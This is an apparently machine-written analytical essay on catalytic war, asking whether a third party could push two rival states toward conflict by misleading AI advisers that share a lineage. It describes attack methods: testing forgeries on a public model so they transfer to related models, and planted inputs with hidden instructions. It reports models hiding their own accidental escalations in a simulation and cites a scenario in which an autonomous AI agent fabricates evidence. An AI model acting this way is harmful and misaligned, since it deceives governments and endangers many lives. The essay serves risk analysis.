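# Could a third party provoke two rival states at once by misleading both their AI advisers?

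## Catalytic war: the Cold War idea and its revival

A catalytic war is one that a third party deliberately starts between two other states. The term came into use in the late 1950s, when strategists worried that a small or newly nuclear state might set the United States and the Soviet Union fighting while staying out of the war. Many came to regard the scheme as unworkable, and no catalytic nuclear war has ever taken place. The idea has since returned, first in writing about nuclear terrorism and then about cyber operations and artificial intelligence. Its latest form concerns the AI systems that help officials read and judge information. Rival governments may use systems derived from similar models, which may make similar mistakes, so a third party might hope to mislead both governments with one piece of planted material.

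The political scientist James Johnson (2021) explains in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* that the name comes from chemistry. A catalyst speeds up a reaction between other substances and is left unchanged, and Cold War strategists imagined a state that would provoke a superpower war and be left unharmed. A catalyst also can't make two substances react if they have no tendency to do so, and a third party likewise needs two states that already fear each other and half expect an attack.

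### Neighbouring kinds of war

Wars differ in who decides to start them and how well those people understand what they are doing. In a deliberate war, a government knowingly chooses to fight. In an inadvertent war, a government takes a defensive step without seeing how threatening it looks to the other side, and causes an escalation it never wanted. Johnson adopts a definition of accidental nuclear war in which the states involved make no "deliberate and properly informed decision" to use their weapons. Human error, a system fault or a breakdown in procedure can each cause such a war.

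Johnson classifies catalytic war as accidental war, even though a third party intends it. The label makes sense from the two belligerents' perspective, because each may give its orders deliberately but on information that the third party has falsified.

The instigator of a catalytic war gets large powers to do the fighting, whereas in a proxy war a large power arms or pays a smaller fighter to hurt a rival without fighting it directly. "Bait and bleed", a term used by the political scientist John Mearsheimer, is closer to catalytic war. It means luring two rivals into a long war so that they exhaust each other while the baiting state keeps its own strength. But the term describes a purpose, which the state may pursue by open diplomacy. Catalytic war is a way of starting a war, and the instigator can have a different purpose, such as rescue.

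### Kahn's ambitious and desperate nations

Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, discussed both purposes in an essay for *Arms Control*, a 1960 special issue of the journal *Daedalus*. He listed five ways a war might begin, roughly from most to least likely: accident; the "rationality of irrationality", a game of chicken in which both governments commit themselves irrevocably and neither swerves; calculation; escalation from a smaller conflict; and catalytic war. Last place on this list meant very unlikely, because Kahn thought even accidental war improbable. He ranked accident first only because, with careful governments on both sides, he thought the other causes even less likely.

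In the usual version, a power that ranks third, fourth or fifth in the world gets the top two to destroy each other, and so moves up two places. Kahn noted that this prospect was a major reason some people feared the spread of nuclear weapons to "ambitious" states. He found it implausible himself, because the risks to the instigator were so great that he could hardly believe a government would decide to do this and carry it out. More important, he expected the United States and the Soviet Union to adopt slow-reacting forces "with a lot of stops in them" before any decision for all-out war, so a third party would have to do far more than people imagined to provoke one. But he did not rule it out for a state that tried hard enough and had a large enough capability.

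Kahn took the case of a desperate nation more seriously than that of an ambitious one. If India were losing a war to China, getting the United States to strike China and Russia would solve its problem, and it might think any method of doing so as good as any other. Or China, hard pressed over Formosa (Taiwan), might tell the Russians that it would attack the United States the next day, and that they might as well join in because the Americans would strike them in any case. China would not need to deceive anybody, because it would be relying on what the Russians already believed about how the United States would retaliate.

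Such cases led Kahn to suggest a wider definition, covering any method by which a nation uses military or diplomatic power to embroil larger nations or widen a conflict. By that standard the First World War was a catalytic war, with Serbia and Austria as the catalysts. Johnson adopts the wider definition, although it also covers much ordinary alliance politics, including wars in which everyone knew who had started what. The narrower definition, which requires a deliberate act whose true author at least one belligerent fails to recognise, is the useful one for the question of misled advisers.

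Scholars also use the word "catalytic" for a different strategy, in which a weaker state stirs up a crisis to draw in a powerful patron. Vipin Narang, a political scientist who has classified the nuclear strategies of regional powers, calls this a catalytic posture when the state uses its arsenal, or hints about one, to alarm the patron into helping. The usual examples are Israel in the 1973 war and South Africa in the 1980s, both seeking help from the United States, although historians dispute what Israel's leaders intended. Kahn's example of a losing India has something in common with both this strategy and catalytic war in the narrow sense. But a state seeking a patron's help wants the patron to know who is raising the alarm, whereas the instigator of a catalytic war fails if its victims discover its role. The state seeking help will also often settle for arms or diplomatic protection.

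### Schelling on mischief and the urge to strike first

Thomas Schelling, an economist at Harvard, contributed the part of the theory that has held up best. *Meteors, Mischief, and War* (Schelling, 1960) began with novels because novelists had so far been more explicit than analysts about how an unintended war might start. In Nevil Shute's *On the Beach*, Albania bombs Naples, and then a bomb of unknown origin hits Tel Aviv. The Americans and the British make gestures at Cairo, Cairo responds by bombing Washington, and the United States retaliates against Russia. Schelling suspected that this was too easy. He thought such a story leaves out the most important step, because "accidents do not cause war. Decisions cause war."

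An accident, a false alarm or a piece of mischief can start a war only by triggering a decision to attack. Preventing war therefore means constraining those decisions as well as preventing accidents. The same is true of a third party's plot, because however good the trick, someone in government still has to choose to attack.

Schelling argued that a sane government might start a war because its frightened leaders compare it with the worse war they could face if they waited, rather than with peace. Arithmetic that he did not include makes the comparison exact. Let F be the loss that a state expects in a war it starts, S the larger loss it expects if the enemy strikes first, and p the chance its leaders give to the enemy striking if they wait. If peace counts as no loss, the expected loss is pS from waiting and F from striking, so leaders who reason this way will strike once p exceeds F/S.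 That threshold is 10 per cent if S is ten times F, and 90 per cent if F is nine-tenths of S. A third party that uses only false information can leave the weapons, and therefore F and S, unchanged, but it must raise p above the threshold for the leaders of at least one state.

The calculation becomes more dangerous when each side knows that the other is making it too. Each then has reason to fear an attack because the other fears one, and Schelling described an urge to preempt the other's preemption, "and so ad infinitum". Kahn gave an example in which nobody suspects the wrong culprit. An American Polaris submarine accidentally launches missiles at the United States, and its commander manages to tell Washington before they land. The Soviets see the explosions and know that they fired nothing, but they may doubt that the Americans will wait to find that out. The Americans cannot be sure what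 the Soviets have seen, so they too may think it safer to strike than to take the time to explain. An instigator who could cause an unexplained explosion during a crisis would benefit from much of this pressure, whether or not anyone believed its forged evidence.

Schelling's proposed remedy was forces that can survive a surprise attack. If a country's missiles are safe in hardened silos or at sea, firing an hour earlier or later makes little difference. In the arithmetic above, S falls towards F and the threshold rises. The country can wait for better evidence, and its enemy, knowing this, has less reason to be nervous. He therefore distinguished the risk of accidents from the risk of accidental war. Keeping bombers constantly in the air might well cause more accidents than keeping them on the ground, but it would remove much of the reason to act in haste.

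A force that can launch within fifteen minutes may deter an enemy very well, but at each alarm its commanders must choose whether to risk starting a war by mistake or losing their means of retaliation. Schelling also saw a dilemma in deterrent threats, because much of what a state does to make its enemy afraid to attack also makes the enemy afraid to wait. An outsider can exploit that fear of waiting. He hoped that Washington and Moscow would prepare some means of reassuring each other after an accident or "possible mischief by a third party".

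### Kobe's theory and the case against it

Donald Kobe's *A theory of catalytic war* appeared in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in 1962. In Johnson's account of the theory, a third party attacks one nuclear power, the victim blames its rival, and a "chain reaction of retaliation and counter-retaliation" follows. This sequence depends on three assumptions. The victim misattributes the attack, at least for long enough to retaliate. Both powers have some policy of retaliation, whether massive, proportional or finite, since a power without one would deter nobody. The instigator believes that it stands to gain more from the war than it risks losing to a retaliatory attack on itself, a point that Johnson apparently also takes from Kobe.

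Reliable retaliation strengthens a deterrent, but it also makes it easier for an outsider to provoke a state into retaliating. The extreme case is the Doomsday Machine, which Kahn invented to argue that no government should want one. It was a computer connected to sensors all over the United States and to a device that could destroy the earth. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded on American soil, the computer would set off the device without any human decision. Kahn objected that nobody could control such a machine. A further problem is that it would respond the same way no matter who had set off the bombs, so any party with five bombs could trigger the destruction of the earth.

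Many strategists dismissed catalytic war, mainly because the two superpowers actually had survivable arsenals and could absorb a provocation, investigate it and talk. According to Johnson, the risk was remote to begin with, and better early-warning systems, better communication channels and some tacit cooperation between Washington and Moscow lowered it further.

Fred Iklé argued in 1960, in an article that Johnson cites, that the dangers of discovery outweighed anything a minor power could hope to gain by provoking such a war. Even a state that hid its role successfully could be exposed later, and exposure would almost guarantee its destruction. Others objected that the war itself might destroy the country that provoked it.

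These objections are strong, but they depend on facts about particular states. The argument from patience applies to governments that can safely wait. A country with a small arsenal, an exposed command system and an enemy a few minutes' flight away faces a high S and a low threshold, and Johnson names North Korea, India and Pakistan as states whose command systems may be weaker than those of their rivals. Fear of exposure restrains an instigator who has a capital city to lose and who thinks the victims will eventually trace the act. Neither the Soviet Union nor the United States of 1960 is much of a guide to cases where those conditions don't hold.

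### From terrorism to artificial intelligence

Terrorists were the obvious example of an instigator with no capital to lose. Johnson dates the discussion of nuclear terrorism to the mid-1970s, and its urgency to the attacks of September 2001 and the exposure in 2003 of the network through which Abdul Qadeer Khan had supplied nuclear know-how to Libya, North Korea and Iran. Robert Ayson's *After a Terrorist Nuclear Attack* (2010) then connected nuclear terrorism to the older idea of catalytic war by examining what catalytic effects a terrorist bomb might have on relations between states.

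Johnson, drawing on Ayson, describes the worst case as an explosion in the middle of a crisis between two nuclear-armed states. The group responsible might falsely claim that the victim's rival had approved the attack, and frightened leaders would give little weight to the rival's denials. The example is India and Pakistan, where a group would choose a moment like the Kargil conflict of 1999 or the stand-off of 2019. If the accused state could identify the attackers beyond doubt, it might show that it had no part in the plot by taking military action against them. But identifying them takes time and good evidence, and both are scarce in a crisis.

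The terrorist version is weakest at its first step, because specialists think it extremely unlikely, though not impossible, that a group will steal nuclear material and set off a weapon, or build a crude one. Some writers therefore asked whether a group could provoke a war without a bomb. In a 2009 study for an international commission on non-proliferation and disarmament, Jason Fritz warned that terrorists might find it easier to break into a state's nuclear command system than to acquire or build a weapon. Peter Hayes's *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2018) also examines the link between non-state attackers and unintended war, and Johnson cites it on the vulnerability of American Minuteman missile silos to cyberattack.

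Johnson takes from *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a study of autonomy and AI in nuclear forces by Michael Horowitz, Paul Scharre and Alexander Velez-Green, the point that operators who are overconfident in a sophisticated system may not check for false alarms or missed attacks. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. It helps an instigator, because a forged warning works only if nobody questions it.

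Johnson combines these ideas in a 2021 article. His central claim is that setting two nuclear powers against each other is becoming more accessible and more plausible for a non-state actor than acquiring its own nuclear weapon. The instigator can set off Schelling's mechanism without a physical attack, which makes it easier to trigger. A simulated attack, created by a false alert for instance, can lead one or both rivals to believe that a real one is imminent and that pre-emption is their best or only option.

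In Johnson's view, four conditions make matters worse and reinforce one another. The first is the complexity of the information that reaches decision-makers. The US Air Force describes its data as very noisy and growing in volume, speed and variety, and leaders who cannot verify a report's source may trust it too much or too little. The second is leaders' dependence on systems that an intruder can corrupt. The third is a shortage of reliable information in a crisis, and the fourth is that leaders facing this shortage may abandon their usual caution and strike first.

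Automation of nuclear command and control is another condition. Johnson writes that operators at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian aerospace defence command, have less than three minutes to assess and confirm the first signs of an attack. AI may speed up this process and give people even less opportunity to question it. The other two conditions are disinformation, which machine learning makes cheaper to produce and more convincing, and the growth in the number of nuclear rivalries. The Cold War had one central pair of enemies, with decades of practice at managing each other. Today's pairs include India and Pakistan, the United States and China, and the United States and North Korea, some of which have weak arrangements for calming a crisis.

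Johnson gives human psychology a large role throughout. People under stress read ambiguous events as threats, see patterns they would otherwise ignore, and hold on to what they already believe. In his account, conflict results from a breakdown of bargaining between people, and machines aggravate it but are not the sole cause.

Four fictional scenarios illustrate how a third party might cause escalation. In the first, a non-state group runs a cyber operation against two states so that each blames the other, which Johnson calls a "double-sided catalytic attack", citing Herbert Lin's *Escalation Dynamics and Conflict Termination in Cyberspace* (2012). In the second, somebody floods social media with false satellite images of mobile missile launchers on the move, and the state that feels threatened escalates. In the third, a state's insurgent allies send a swarm of small drones to spy, which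 leads the target to expect an attack from the state itself. In the fourth, a state hires hackers to forge a video of a second state's commanders planning a first strike on a third state. The hackers leak the video into the third state's AI-assisted intelligence system, and that state escalates in response.

The best-known real case gives these claims only slight support. In 2016 a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons, and the Pakistani defence minister replied on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Johnson treats the exchange as a modern form of the catalytic idea. It shows a senior official reacting in public to a fabrication, but the story misled only one of the two governments, the Israeli defence ministry disowned it, and neither side is reported to have moved any forces.

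Johnson says all his scenarios start with two nuclear-armed adversaries already in a crisis or a period of tension, with unequal information and with technology that works as described. Under those conditions, a small provocation is enough to start a war. He also concedes that a cyberattack on a nuclear command network would require intelligence, rehearsal and technical knowledge beyond the reach of opportunistic groups, though he expects AI to make such an attack easier, mainly by making it easier to distort the information around the network. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, a shorter version of his argument published by the Modern War Institute, adds that the scenario with the false launcher images could end better if detection software exposed the forgery in time or the accused state reassured its rival through a back channel.

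As Johnson points out in other words, the danger is the chance that a third party can carry out the deception multiplied by the chance that the deception then leads to escalation. In his article, he gives reasons to think that both chances have risen but estimates neither, and he ends by asking for war games that would measure how far his aggravating conditions affect human decisions. According to a review from the Arms Control Association, his book *AI and the Bomb* (2023) extends the idea of catalytic war to non-nuclear states and non-state actors that use AI to provoke a nuclear war among other states.

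### Language models, AI advisers and model lineage

The AI in Johnson's 2021 article mostly sifts sensor data, recognises patterns or forges images and sound. He describes the systems of that time as "narrow", meaning that each does a specific task. His argument does not require the two rivals to use similar systems, and an instigator who wants to deceive both must find something that works on each. The possibility that one deception might work on both depends on a newer kind of software and on how its makers produce it.

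A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Its developers run an enormous amount of writing through a network of adjustable numbers, called weights, and keep changing the weights to improve the predictions. Further training then teaches the model to follow instructions and answer questions. Whatever the model retains from training is stored in the weights, so anyone who copies the weights has copied the model. Many systems also use retrieval, in which software looks up documents relevant to a person's question and gives them to the model before it answers.

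An AI adviser is a system of this kind that helps government officials gather, summarise or judge information, or suggests courses of action. It might condense a night's reports into a page, assess whether a video is genuine, or set out possible responses to a troop movement. It can influence a decision to strike first even if it has no authority over weapons. In the pre-emption calculation, it mainly affects p, the leaders' estimate of the chance that the enemy is about to strike, which is what an instigator wants to change.

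A model's lineage is the weights, training data and other models' outputs from which its developers built it. Many developers take weights that another company has published and train them further. Those who train a model from scratch still use much the same public web pages as everyone else. Developers can also train a new model on an older one's outputs, a method called distillation, which can pass on the older model's tendencies and errors along with its skills. Two rival defence ministries could therefore rely on AI advisers with a common ancestor, perhaps without either knowing it.

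## Why a weakness shared by both rivals would matter

If two hostile governments rely on related AI advisers, a third party gains from it only when one deception can fool both advisers, and when fooling both achieves something that fooling one would not. The argument that this could lead to war has six premises:

1. A third party wants the two states to fight.
2. Both states consult AI advisers in a crisis.
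3. The advisers share a vulnerability, so some inputs mislead both.
4. One planted input reaches both advisers in time to matter.
5. Each adviser misreads the input as hostile action by the other state.
6. Officials on both sides act before anybody finds the error.

All six must hold, so the argument is no stronger than its weakest premise and probably a good deal weaker.

### How much of the argument is in print

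No published work appears to make the whole argument, though several make parts of it. Johnson's "double-sided catalytic attack" covers the third party's aim, the mutual blame and the hasty decisions. In the version the Modern War Institute published, one state eventually strikes to forestall an attack, and the other sees the strike as unprovoked aggression. The instigator has to deceive both states. A shared vulnerability would make the second deception easier once the first had worked, but nothing in the scenario does.

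That idea comes from research on AI systems in general. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, observe that few organisations can afford to build the most advanced models, so many AI systems will probably run on a small number of similar ones. They expect these systems to share failures, security weaknesses and biases, and they think overlapping training data could make this worse. In a different chapter, they discuss AI advisers in high-stakes military decisions and warn of rapid, unintended escalation. But they do not discuss military rivals relying on similar models in either passage.

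Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, come closer because they address deception in war. They argue that common AI architectures produce an "algorithmic monoculture", which reduces the variety of thinking that commanders need to recognise deception and surprise. But they ask how Western defence institutions can preserve their own commanders' judgement, and a monoculture that extends across two hostile armed forces goes beyond that question.

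There is good evidence that at least one major power consults AI advisers in wartime. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) write in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that US Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Palantir's Maven Smart System in Operation Epic Fury. A third party could mislead both sides' AI advisers only if the rival consults them too.

*The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) describes how American and Chinese systems could become related. The Pentagon's most advanced systems depend on commercial models from companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and Chinese firms imitate such models by distillation, which works even when the weights are secret. Elbaum worries that the United States will lose its lead, but the imitations may also inherit weaknesses. More directly, both countries could build on the same open model.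 Hammond and colleagues reproduce a promotional video that shows one of Palantir's military planning tools running on GPT-NeoX-20B, an older model whose weights anybody can download.

Both governments read the same public internet, so one item could probably reach both advisers easily, but it may change on the way. Hammond and colleagues had a language model, GPT-3.5, rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, testing after each rewrite how well the model could answer ten factual questions about the original article. Correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. A deception that depends on exact wording, or on tiny changes to an image, might not survive a few summaries and translations. A simple false claim has a better chance, but the two advisers may still receive different versions of it.

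Scepticism about AI and nuclear weapons is often about the danger of AI launching the weapons itself. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that a fixation on this danger draws attention away from more realistic threats. The argument about misled advisers is compatible with that criticism, because people make every decision in the scenario.

### What misleading the second government adds

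Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, gives an example of one-sided provocation. The instigator is an AI agent that earns the money for its own computing and runs without human involvement. It poses online as an independent analyst of state B's missile programmes and builds such a good record that state A's intelligence agencies follow it. During a crisis it publishes fabricated evidence that B has dispersed warheads to a forward base, and A raises the readiness of its forces. Panda concedes that the scenario assumes A is not using AI agents of similar ability.

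B's leaders know that they have moved no warheads. They can deny the report, offer proof or keep their forces visibly at rest. Schelling hoped rivals would prepare this kind of reassurance in advance. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) notes that crisis bargaining often requires leaders to consider their opponents' point of view, or to slow events down until cooler heads prevail. When only one government has been provoked, the other can still respond calmly and has a strong interest in doing so.

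If the deception also works on B, neither government can calm the other. B's leaders think A has done something hostile, so they accuse and threaten A while denying any wrongdoing of their own, and A's leaders have good reason to disbelieve the denials. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) distinguishes the pressure to escalate from the capacity to de-escalate, and cites the Cuban missile crisis as a case where both were high. Misleading a second government increases the pressure and reduces the capacity.

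A shared weakness also changes what each side sees when it checks its adviser's report. Suppose, with invented figures, that a report leads A's leaders to put the chance of an attack by B at 20 per cent. They then look at B's forces, which they think would have an 80 per cent chance of being on alert if B meant to attack and a 20 per cent chance if it did not. They revise their estimate using Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence. If B's forces are at rest, the estimate falls to about 6 per cent. If the same planted input has put B on alert, it rises to 50 per cent. Leaders who consider being struck first four times as bad as striking first have a threshold of 25 per cent in the pre-emption calculation, so they would wait in the first case and attack in the second.

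A's leaders reasonably take B's alert as confirmation of the report, because they falsely assume the two are independent. In fact, one planted input caused both. B's leaders make the same mistake about A. Better satellites would not correct it, because the alerts they show are real.

A shared vulnerability also saves the instigator work. To deceive two unrelated advisers, the instigator would probably have to learn how each responds, make two forgeries that do not contradict each other, and deliver them within hours or days of each other. Investigators might also be able to trace each extra forgery. One input that works on both advisers avoids much of this work and risk, though the instigator would still have to get it to both.

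### Each government knows its own plans

A single input often can't alarm both governments, although the argument so far has assumed that it can. Suppose the instigator forges an order for A's missile forces to strike B at dawn. The forgery may fool both advisers, but it should alarm only B, because A's leaders know that they gave no such order. It may even backfire, since A's leaders now know that somebody is forging their orders and can warn B. The accused government also knows the truth in Panda's story of the dispersed warheads and in Johnson's scenario of a forged video in which commanders plan a first strike.

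Leaders do not know everything about their own forces. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, points out that fear of cyberattack might lead states to give local commanders authority to use nuclear weapons, and a president in such a state might wonder for a while whether a commander had used that authority. But leaders can question their own officers much more easily than they can find out what an enemy intends.

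False flags have a similar limitation. In an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment (2017), the cyber-policy scholar Tim Maurer defined a false flag attack as one in which the attacker pretends to be another real actor, so that any retaliation falls on that actor. An intrusion that appears to come from B can deceive A but not B. To deceive both, the instigator would need two deceptions, posing as B in A's networks and as A in B's, and would lose the advantage of needing only one input.

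Related models tend to give similar answers, but provoking both states requires A to blame B and B to blame A. If both advisers name B as the culprit, B's officials will know that the answer is wrong. The shared weakness could instead be a habit that depends on who is asking, such as suspecting the user's main enemy or overlooking third parties. Otherwise, both advisers would have to give the same incomplete answer ("a foreign military did this") and leave each government to fill in the name.

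Language models have shown such a weakness in simulation. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), models played the leaders of opposing states in nuclear crises, and 18 of the 21 games had at least one accidental escalation. The models interpreted their opponents' accidents as deliberate aggression and, despite prompting, failed to disclose their own. Models that brief officials may behave differently, but a third party could use this misreading to provoke both sides, because it directs each side's suspicion at its opponent.

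The objection from self-knowledge is much weaker when neither government can check the claim against its own orders. The simplest case is an attack by an unknown party. For example, an explosion might sink a merchant ship in waters that both navies patrol, and the instigator might post an altered recording of the minutes before it. If both advisers wrongly conclude that the recording contains a military submarine firing a torpedo, self-knowledge makes things worse, because each government knows that its own navy did not fire and, in a crisis, its rival is the obvious suspect.

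Officials can be quick to blame the obvious suspect. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that somebody had broken into its military networks. Acton recounts that American officials assumed Iraq was responsible, but the intruders were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. He argues that attribution improves with time, but a crisis may force leaders to decide before investigators have finished. In this case, however, only one government misjudged the intrusion, and it did so without an AI adviser.

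An instigator who wants each state to blame the other must also keep the two governments from sharing what they find. If A and B each discover an intrusion and learn that the other had one too, a third party becomes a much better explanation. The deception then works only if each thinks the other staged the intrusion into its own systems.

**A falsehood about a third country** also avoids the objection. Suppose the government of a country between A and B has collapsed, and forged pictures show unmarked troops seizing its chemical weapons. The leaders of A and B each know the troops are not their own, so they suspect each other. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* lists several ways a conflict among smaller states can bring great powers on opposing sides into direct confrontation. Their forces may run into each other by accident, their commitments may trap them, a crisis may escalate, or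 an ally may drag them in. All four can start from a false belief about the smaller country.

Two-sided provocation does not strictly require both advisers to make the same mistake. A lie can alarm one government because it believes the story and the other because it suspects its rival of inventing it. Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, mentions Russia's false claim that Ukraine was building a "dirty bomb", a device that scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. The claim came from a party to the war, so it was not a catalytic act. Western governments did not believe it, but they worried that Moscow might use it as a pretext for escalation.

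The third country could also reassure the rivals. If it has a working government, that government knows its own plans, and whichever great power is its ally can ask about them. The deception should work best where neither rival has reliable contacts.

**A sequence** starts with a forgery that alarms one government and relies on that government's response to alarm the other. The steps are:

- A forged order persuades B's adviser, and then B's leaders, that A is about to strike.
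- B disperses its mobile missiles and puts its forces on alert.
- A's satellites detect these movements, which are real.
- A's adviser interprets them as preparation for an attack, and A goes on alert too.
- B's leaders take A's alert as proof that the forged order was genuine.

A's leaders know they issued no order, but that does not explain why B's missiles are moving. They may never have seen the forgery, or may not realise that B believes it.

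The most plausible way to alarm both sides is probably to fool B's adviser with a forged document, so that B goes on alert and A reacts to accurate information about that alert. This hardly depends on whether the two advisers share a model lineage, because only one has to be fooled. A shared weakness could still do harm by hiding the reason for B's alert. If A's adviser recognises the document as a forgery and flags that B has probably seen it, A's leaders can work out why B is frightened and try to reassure it. They lose that chance if their adviser is also fooled or ignores the document altogether.

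### Errors by chance and errors by design

Researchers can measure how often two models are wrong on the same questions. This error correlation describes ordinary inputs, not ones chosen to cause trouble. An example with invented numbers shows how much this correlation can matter.

Let p be the chance that a misleading item fools either adviser, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if they always occur together. Score an adviser 1 when the item fools it and 0 when it does not. Each score then has an average of p and a variance of p(1 − p), and the covariance of the two scores is ρp(1 − p). The covariance also equals the chance that the item fools both, minus p². Rearranging gives

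chance of fooling both = p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each adviser is fooled by 10 per cent of items and their errors are independent, an item fools both 1 per cent of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, an item fools both 5.5 per cent of the time, even though each adviser's own error rate is still 10 per cent.

As joint failures become more likely, the chance that the item fools exactly one adviser falls from 18 to 9 per cent, and the chance that it fools neither rises from 81 to 85.5 per cent. Similar advisers are therefore not clearly worse than different ones when errors are accidental. They produce fewer false alarms overall, but a larger share affects both sides, leaving neither calm.

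An attacker changes this calculation by choosing the input. Suppose the attacker has a copy of A's adviser, tests many forgeries on it, discards the nine in ten that fail and plants one that works. That forgery is almost certain to fool A. The chance that it also fools B is p + ρ(1 − p), which is 10 per cent if errors are independent and 55 per cent if the correlation is 0.5. At the same correlation of 0.5, a forgery that had not been tested first would fool both about once in 18 attempts.

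An instigator who could test forgeries on both advisers would not need the advisers to be related. Even if their errors were independent, about one forgery in a hundred would fool both, so the instigator would need about 100 attempts on average. Correlated errors would reduce that to about 18. But governments are unlikely to let outsiders test their systems, so a realistic instigator will experiment on a public model and hope that forgeries that fool it also fool related models. Common lineage is most useful to an attacker who cannot test the advisers directly.

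Even so, error correlation is not a reliable guide to such an attack. The calculation treats the forgeries as ordinary misleading items, but an attacker can also make changes that no honest source would produce, such as hidden instructions or carefully altered pixels. Two models might make the same historical mistakes because they drew on the same web pages, yet respond differently to those pixels. They might also share a flaw that an attacker can find, even if they seldom make the same ordinary mistakes. Experimenters therefore have to measure transfer separately, by testing how well an adversarial input made against one model works on another.

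### A worked example of an attack

The following figures are also invented. They describe one attempt by a third party that already wants a war between two states, A and B, with AI advisers. The planted input has a 0.6 chance of misleading A's adviser. If it succeeds, its chance of also misleading B's adviser is 0.8 when the two advisers share a lineage, or 0.2 when they don't. The last row is the product of the chances in each column.

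| Step | Two-sided, shared lineage | Two-sided, separate lineage | One-sided, A only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input misleads A's adviser | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Input then misleads B's adviser | 0.8 | 0.2 | not needed |
| Input arrives in time | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A's officials act on it | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| B's officials act on it | 0.1 | 0.1 | not needed |
| **Chance of success** | **0.00144** | **0.00036** | **0.018** |

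Shared lineage makes two-sided provocation four times as likely, at about 1 in 700 instead of 1 in 2,800. That ratio depends only on the chosen values of 0.8 and 0.2. With 0.5 and 0.4, shared lineage would make two-sided provocation only 25% more likely. The other figures affect the size of the danger but not the ratio, because they change both two-sided columns by the same factor.

One-sided provocation is far more likely than either, at about 1 in 56. This follows from the structure of the example, because provoking both sides requires everything that provoking A requires, and more. The table slightly understates the one-sided plan's chances, since an input should reach one adviser in time more often than it reaches two. On these figures, an instigator who would be satisfied with an attack by A would do better to concentrate on A.

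However, the comparison does not account for a calm rival's efforts to prevent an attack. In the table, A's officials have the same 0.1 chance of acting whether B is trying to reassure them or is on alert itself. If B's reassurance averted the attack in 92 per cent of the cases where A would otherwise have acted, the one-sided figure would fall from 0.018 to 0.00144, the same as for two-sided provocation with shared lineage. Few governments could count on that success rate in a crisis, and a lower one would narrow the gap without closing it.

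The least realistic assumption is that the two sides' officials decide independently. Each government watches the other, and if A's officials order an alert or an attack, B's officials become more likely to act. The formula for correlated errors also applies to these decisions. If officials on each side act with a chance of 0.1 and their decisions have a correlation of 0.5, both sides act 5.5 per cent of the time instead of 1 per cent. The chance that two-sided provocation succeeds is then 0.00792 for shared lineage and 0.00198 for separate lineage. Correlation between the officials' decisions therefore has a larger effect than the change in lineage. The officials' reactions could also make it less likely that both sides act, if one government sees the other mobilise and backs down.

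Finally, a war can begin with an attack by one side. If the instigator needs only one government to act, and officials again decide independently, an input that misleads A's adviser has about a 0.031 chance of leading at least one side to act under shared lineage, and about 0.021 under separate lineage. Shared lineage therefore raises this chance by a little under half, compared with a fourfold increase in the chance that both act. It matters most to an instigator whose plan fails if one side attacks and the other stays calm, does not strike back and tries to end the conflict.

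## How models of common origin fail on the same inputs

In the worked example, an input that fools A's adviser has a 0.8 chance of also fooling B's if the two share a lineage, and a 0.2 chance if they don't. Nobody appears to have measured these chances for military AI advisers, but researchers have measured similar ones for other tasks. A common origin made a large difference in some of these tests and almost none in others. The size of the difference depends largely on what the models have in common, and on whether the input is an ordinary hard question or a deliberate attack.

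Shared weights, distillation, overlapping data and similar training methods can each give two models the same weakness. A government that adopts a commercial model will probably fine-tune it, meaning train it further on its own material, so a shared weakness matters here only if it remains afterward.

### The same weights in two users' hands

Fine-tuning adjusts a trained model with a much smaller set of new examples. LoRA, a popular method that takes less computing power, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. Most of what the model can do still comes from its original training, so two ministries that download the same model and tune it separately may both keep many of its flaws.

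The largest test of this idea used image classifiers. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) describes 352 models from 21 families of public weights, fine-tuned with four techniques on four datasets. The researchers treated each model in turn as a target and tested it with images altered to fool related models. After more than 20,000 comparisons, *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) concluded that an attacker who had only the public weights did almost as well as one with full access to the tuned model, so keeping the tuning secret gave the owner little protection.

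The evidence for language models is less alarming. *Snare* (2026) tested adversarial text on three model families and found that it transferred much less well between an original model and a version with a LoRA add-on. But *Snare* proposes a defence against such attacks, so its add-ons may disrupt transfer more than a ministry's ordinary tuning would.

Adapted models can keep making almost all the same ordinary mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared two of Meta's Llama models, one that handles only text and an apparent relative that also handles images. On multiple-choice questions that both got wrong, the models chose the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers. A model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99.8 per cent of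 their joint mistakes, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them.

However, models that start from identical weights can still make different errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked models to judge which of two answers was better. Two copies of a Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had been fine-tuned in the same way but with different random seeds. Their error correlation was only 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Random differences in training seem to be enough to change a model's verdict on close calls.

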